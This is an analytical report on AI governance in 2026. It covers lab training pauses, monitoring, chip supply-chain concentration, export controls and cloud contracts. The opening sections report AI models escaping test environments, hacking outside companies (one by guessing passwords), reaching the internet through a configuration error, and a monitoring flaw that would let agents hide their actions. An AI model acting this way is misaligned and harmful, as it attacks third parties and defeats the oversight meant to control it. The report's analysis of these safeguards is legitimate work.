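In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*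 (2026) explains that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to these measures. Smaller training runs continued.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't seem to have required the RL pause. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved in the break-in. The danger came from internal testing, where OpenAI had not been monitoring every run that used tools. In its later technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework.

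OpenAI also now lets a small group of on-duty employees halt a run, at least for a while, even if the chief executive approved it. Its new monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

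OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, a model training in an environment that should have had no internet access used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning training and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of AI agents look for other routes to the internet. A few internal services for logging, metrics and authentication still had connections that might lead there, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

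That pause ended on 1 October, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so an outsider could easily have believed in mid-October that the pause was still on. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

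Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had inspected OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

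On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier it had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good result on one model was weak evidence about the next. The case also suggests that researchers can affect a release without threatening to resign, though two security incidents had also given OpenAI reason to be cautious.

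In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. According to WPXI, he also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He still opposes a full stop, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

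After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a limit on models that build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

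### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta had similar incidents in the same months. According to KTVU's timeline, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. The hack became public in August.

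Neither Meta nor Google seems to have announced a training pause like OpenAI's. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the wider industry did not need to slow down. Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today. Companies can also restrict a launch for commercial reasons or because they are short of computing power.

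xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI was still holding back its largest run, and does not appear to have announced any delay of its own. That is fairly weak evidence about what happened inside these three labs, because a lab can postpone a training run without telling anyone.

### Whether the delays were real

Tech Trenches makes the critics' case against Anthropic's delay, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest RL run. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs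 Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that makes the same point about both companies.

These releases are compatible with a real delay, because Anthropic postponed pretraining of a future model and was selling models it had already trained. The delay therefore cost Anthropic little revenue at the time. Any loss will come later, if the next model reaches customers after a competitor's.

Anthropic might also have waited anyway. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training, as part of a natural cycle. This would be hard to rule out even if the start date were known, because it depends on what Anthropic would have done without its safety concerns.

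Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft, so its November announcement was not entirely new. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure makes it quite unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was or whether safety was the main reason.

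Defenders answer that the labs gave up things they value. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's staff, though probably a much larger share of those who can train a frontier model. The company also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

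OpenAI said its changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These claims are easier to believe than one about an unpublished schedule, because hundreds of employees would know if the company had made them up. But they don't show that training slowed by as much as the labs say, because a lab that postpones one run can use the chips for another or to serve customers.

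Mythos is the strongest example of a lab giving up revenue by holding back a model, since Anthropic kept it for months from most customers, who would presumably have paid for it. No public figure exists for the loss. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, accepts only part of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances.

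Jacob Young, a third commenter on LessWrong, expected that an insider would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover to race ahead. That is plausible for an outright lie that many employees could recognize. Whistleblowing is a weaker check on a delay that is real but shorter than announced. It also depends on employees being willing to speak, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged its staff from doing so.

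Outside evaluators with an employee's access could do better. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR left before the postponed run would have started, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei says embedded evaluators have since begun work at the company. They could confirm when pretraining starts if they had access to the company's computing schedules. Checking the 14-day wait would be harder, because they would need a record of every job that used the new model and would have to judge whether each one was safety research or an attempt to make the next model more capable. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will do this.

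## How much can chip makers and their suppliers decide?

To train a model, a lab needs accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and it can't make them itself. Nvidia designs most accelerators. TSMC prints the circuits and joins them to fast memory from three other companies. For the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build.

### What a refusal would stop

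If Nvidia stopped selling to a lab, the lab and the cloud companies that rent chips to it would keep the chips they had. Training runs already under way could continue, but a larger run that needed new chips would be delayed. The lab could turn to AMD's chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Designing a new chip would take longer. Google took about 15 months to get its first TPU from design into its data centres, and that chip could run trained models but couldn't train them. A chip that can train frontier models usually takes two or three years.

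TSMC would be much harder to replace because it makes the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Plants in Taiwan do 92% of the world's leading-edge chip fabrication, according to figures compiled by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. If those plants stopped, new accelerators from nearly every brand would run out within months. Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, but engineers have to rework a design before a different company can manufacture it. Even TSMC takes years to bring a new plant into production. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

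High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. If one of them stopped, the other two could not quickly fill the gap, so Nvidia and its rivals would ship fewer accelerators. Even Samsung, an established memory maker, reportedly took about a year and a half to get one version of this memory through Nvidia's tests.

ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest circuit patterns. If it refused to sell new ones, chip makers could keep using their installed machines as long as ASML supplied parts and engineers, but TSMC would have great difficulty expanding. ASML and its partners spent about two decades turning EUV from a research project into a production tool, and a newcomer would probably need many years even with their example to copy.

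The suppliers furthest from the labs are the hardest to replace but the least able to single out one lab. ASML sells to chip manufacturers. If it withheld scanners from TSMC, it would hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, as well as people buying new phones. Nvidia can favour or neglect a particular lab, but that lab can get chips from other suppliers.

### An index of concentration

Antitrust agencies measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is

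$$50^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 = 2{,}500 + 900 + 400 = 3{,}800.$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal-sized firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, here about 2.6.

Akimitsu put the whole supply chain on this scale as of July 2026. For minerals, the shares belong to countries instead of firms.

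| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | none given |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
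| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | none given |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (top five) | none given |
| Chip-making equipment overall | 70% (top five) | none given |
| EUV scanners | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

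Accelerators have no published concentration index, but one supplier's 86% share alone adds 86 squared to it, so the index must be at least about 7,400. Electricity has no published index either, because the constraint there is the wait for a grid connection, which is about five years for a typical new American power plant.

The data in the top row are the weakest because they come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, and leave out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT. The real market for frontier models could be much more concentrated. The scores also depend on what is counted. Cen and colleagues applied the same index to business relationships instead of sales and got the equivalent of 540 for compute and hardware. That was still the highest score among the parts of the supply chain they compared, and they expected weighting by revenue to raise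 it.

A high score does not prove that a supplier can dictate terms, since a large enough buyer can push back. Akimitsu makes that point and also distinguishes two ways a supplier can hurt its customers, by raising prices or by cutting off supply. If an input makes up a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about $\theta$ times as much. Gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so even a very large price rise adds little to that cost, but a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

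Accelerators are different because their price matters as well. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Akimitsu uses, puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A 10% rise in server prices would add about 6% to that total. Nvidia can change how much computing a lab can afford by changing its prices, without refusing to sell it anything.

### What Nvidia controls in practice

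In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that cloud GPUs, the accelerators that cloud companies rent out, were "sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025). When its chips sell out, Nvidia decides which customers wait. Most of these choices are between cloud companies, so they affect labs indirectly. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took $60.1 billion from the largest cloud operators and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. Supplying smaller clouds gives labs more places to rent from and makes Nvidia less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design competing chips.

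When chips are scarce, a supplier can refuse a customer without losing much revenue. When the US tightened its export rules in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, replied that the rules would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia could turn away a fairly large customer and sell the same chips to another. This leverage would shrink quickly in a glut.

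Nvidia has also been reserving the memory and packaging that accelerators need. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It agreed to a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the chip packager Amkor and to further investments at SPIL, another packager, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses control of a scarce input to keep it from rivals. Nvidia may only want to secure its own production, but Google, Amazon and AMD still can't buy the memory it reserves.

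Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about $25 of every $100 in sales covered the direct cost of its products. Competition would normally bring that margin down. One reason it hasn't is CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. Labs have spent years tuning their programs to it, and a lab that moves to other hardware has to pay engineers to redo much of that work and find new bugs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) counts both this software and the chips as part of Nvidia's strategic position.

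Nvidia also invests in its customers. In late 2025 it announced a partnership under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Huang later said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Cen and colleagues cite the deal as an example of conflicting press reports, because another outlet reported in the same week of February 2026 that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which was to start with a gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity. These investments help labs buy more chips and give them a reason to choose Nvidia's, so Nvidia gains influence without threatening to withhold chips.

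### Labs with other chips

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so Nvidia has no veto over their training. Anthropic is perhaps a better test of Nvidia's power because it doesn't design its own chips. It had relied mainly on Amazon's and Google's accelerators, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. A month later Nvidia announced that Anthropic would run and scale on Nvidia infrastructure "for the first time". A lab can evidently reach the frontier without Nvidia as its main supplier. OpenAI has relied more heavily on Nvidia, but in October 2025 it signed deals for AMD accelerators and for its own chip, which it is developing with Broadcom.

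These alternatives give a lab a better outside option when it bargains with Nvidia, as in the models above. They help much less with companies further up the supply chain, because TSMC also makes TPUs and Trainium chips, and these use the same kind of memory from the same three suppliers. They can also shift a lab's dependence from Nvidia to a rival, as Anthropic's use of Google's chips does.

### Whether chip makers influence safety decisions

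A chip maker with enough leverage could tell a lab to delay a model or lose its place in the queue for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their pauses in 2026 to security incidents, test results and their own standards, not to pressure from suppliers. Nvidia would have little commercial reason to apply such pressure, because it earns more when labs train more and serve more users. Publicly demanding a delay would also push other labs towards TPUs.

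Chip makers influence release decisions less directly. The number of accelerators a lab can get affects how large its next model is, when training finishes and how many customers it can serve at launch.

The best-documented refusals by chip makers are about where chips go, and governments usually prompted them. In November 2024, for example, the US ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers after investigators found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei processor.

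### Two governments and the H200

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Under a rule issued in January 2026, the US would review licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers for use in the US, a third party in the US had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the US on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

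Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries remained negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew. Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

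Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left as chief executive the week before, and the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia may have made the final decision itself, but China had already largely blocked the trade. Either government could block these sales, so Washington's change of mind had little effect without Beijing's agreement.

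Chinese companies could meanwhile rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

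Under the rule, anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the data centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts selling that much computing to such customers. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

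The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

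The Netherlands controls an earlier stage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light, and a year later it added older models. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can still make fairly advanced chips with such machines by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. The Dutch controls work slowly, since China keeps the machines it already has, but they are probably the hardest to get round, because a scanner is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

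### Why compute can be governed

States focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. Nobody can stop an algorithm from spreading across borders once it is on the internet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is a better target.

- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a data centre that draws a lot of power.
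- It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep a physical chip away from someone.
- It is quantifiable, so a government can set a numerical limit and check it.
- Its supply chain is highly concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

The November rule is an example of the third property. BIS set its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, the H200's predecessor, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

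Sastry and colleagues also consider measures governments could take that are unrelated to trade, such as keeping an international register of AI chips, limiting how many chips can be networked together, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and some of the measures would need technology that does not exist yet. They warn that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power among those who run them, and they advise exempting small-scale computing.

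Smuggling is the most obvious way round the controls, since accelerators are small and valuable and a buyer in a third country can resell them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. But smuggling on the scale needed to train a frontier model is still somewhat detectable, because the smuggler has to gather thousands of chips in one place and find the power to run them.

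Efficiency gains are harder to police. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, 750 chips could in two years do the work of 6,000 today, and a threshold that BIS left unchanged would permit eight times as much work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. Labs with far more chips benefit from the same improvements, so a limit on compute can still keep a rival behind even when it no longer keeps that rival below a fixed level of capability. But a lead offers little protection against a small, specialised model that is dangerous in itself, for instance in biology.

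Export controls also encourage the countries they target to build their own supply. Beijing's refusal of H200s gives Huawei and other Chinese chip designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The controls have not kept Chinese organisations from developing frontier models. Akimitsu counts 164 such models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones, though these counts don't show whose models were the most capable. China's chip manufacturing is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the right light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

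## What do cloud providers control?

Frontier labs do most of their computing in data centres that other companies run. The largest of those companies can rent computing power to a lab, resell the lab's models to their own cloud customers, billing them and keeping a fee, and own part of the lab. Microsoft does all three with OpenAI, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google each do all three with Anthropic.

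Cloud providers that rent out servers matter most for training, because they can turn the servers off. Those that resell models have more influence over who uses a model. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, as Reuters noted, while selling models of their own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing or placement. Anthropic also disclosed that customer verification varies with the channel through which people get access, so its control over who uses Claude is probably uneven.

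Amazon and Google can't use their non-voting Anthropic shares to vote down a training run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such shares generally gain voting rights only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Its main terms were:

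- Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* also reported.
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, so OpenAI could rent servers from anyone.
- Azure remained the only cloud through which other companies' software could call OpenAI's models, with an exception for US national security customers.
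- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon the following month, and in February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft considered legal action in March, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ends exclusive partnership with Microsoft, AWS welcomes models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the dispute to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. This is more likely than Techzine's explanation, the $38 billion deal, because the October terms already let OpenAI rent Amazon's servers.

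OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter in April by changing the contract. OpenAI may now sell through any cloud, although its products still launch on Azure first unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In exchange, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft revise AI pact* (2026), Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models. The Decoder puts that share at 20%. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* adds that OpenAI can no longer end those payments by reaching AGI. By September 2026, OpenAI was offering its models on Amazon's cloud as well as Azure.

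Microsoft had a veto over where OpenAI could sell its models and gave it up for better financial terms. None of the published terms gave Microsoft a veto over training or release.

Microsoft may have settled partly because it needs OpenAI too. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That was perhaps 70% of its AI revenue, an estimate because Microsoft doesn't publish a full-year figure for AI. OpenAI also depended heavily on Microsoft. In the accounts Cape Fear Advisors analysed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft. Both companies have since looked for alternatives, as Emerson would have predicted. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of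 its own.

### Anthropic's investors and landlords

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by October 2025 and Google $3 billion, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025). AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon invested another $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. At the same time, Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, so most of the money Amazon invests could return to it as payment for cloud services. Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion likewise came with an Anthropic order for $30 billion of Azure services.

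Google's influence as an Anthropic shareholder has had explicit limits. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that, according to court filings, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no board seat or observer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of further shares to business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom alongside its public offering.

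The contracts for computing power are much larger than these investments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* went through the October prospectus deal by deal. A week later, Anthropic raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
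|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | Cloud with TPUs | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX (xAI's parent) | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | Cloud, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
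| Microsoft | Cloud with Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | On a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure its building or misses deadlines |

Published totals for Anthropic's compute deals vary because they count different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite The Information's estimate that Anthropic had entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus and put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. The closeness of the two figures doesn't mean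 that one confirms the other. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that a later estimate of $807 billion mixed fixed commitments with spending that might never happen.

Anthropic's own total was $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expected to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The total also included some deals that Anthropic could still cancel and others that depended on conditions. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) put these at about $213.8 billion, just under a quarter of the slightly lower total that Anthropic had published a week earlier.

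### How the contracts bind both sides

The large cloud contracts are "take or pay" deals. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's cloud than it agreed to, it must pay the difference. This gives the cloud provider a reason to build data centres years before it sees the revenue, and gives the lab a claim on capacity that a competitor might otherwise take.

The contract also binds the cloud provider. If Google switched off Anthropic's servers to slow a competitor, that would very likely be a material breach, and if Google didn't restore service, Anthropic could leave and stop owing the rest of the $121.3 billion. Cloud contracts often allow suspensions for narrower reasons. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for instance, lets it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Whether Anthropic negotiated that clause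 away is not public, but a lab whose models had broken into other companies' systems would be in a weak position to dispute a suspension.

SpaceX has the clearest right to stop serving Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus from May, quoted by Willison (2026), the deal was then worth $1.25 billion a month and either party could end it on 90 days' notice. Later agreements raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or less than $1.9 billion a month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. SpaceX is controlled by Elon Musk and trains a competing model. By spring 2027, it will be able to withdraw more computing power, measured by cost, than Anthropic was using a year earlier, although it would lose an enormous customer by doing so.

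### Who loses if demand or training stops

Anthropic would bear the loss first if demand fell. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its computing bills are mostly fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. It owed $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. According to figures thezvi quotes, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover almost two years at that rate if it had no other income or costs. But the payments will grow. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything.

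A lab that stops training, unlike one that loses customers, can use its training chips to serve people. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so during a short pause it could sell much of the capacity that training would have used.

A long pause would be more expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic stopped producing new models while its competitors continued, customers would probably start to leave within months, and it would still have bills to pay until the 2030s. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital already committed "will not let the companies slow down". This claim is too strong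 for delays of a few weeks, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 with contracts like these in force. It is much more plausible for a lab that wants to stop alone for a year.

If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google and Amazon would be left with unpaid bills and less valuable Anthropic shares, and would lose their fees from reselling Claude. They could easily rent the empty servers to someone else during a shortage, but Anthropic is most likely to fail when demand for AI in general has fallen and few customers would want them. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, bad debts and promised revenue that never arrives.

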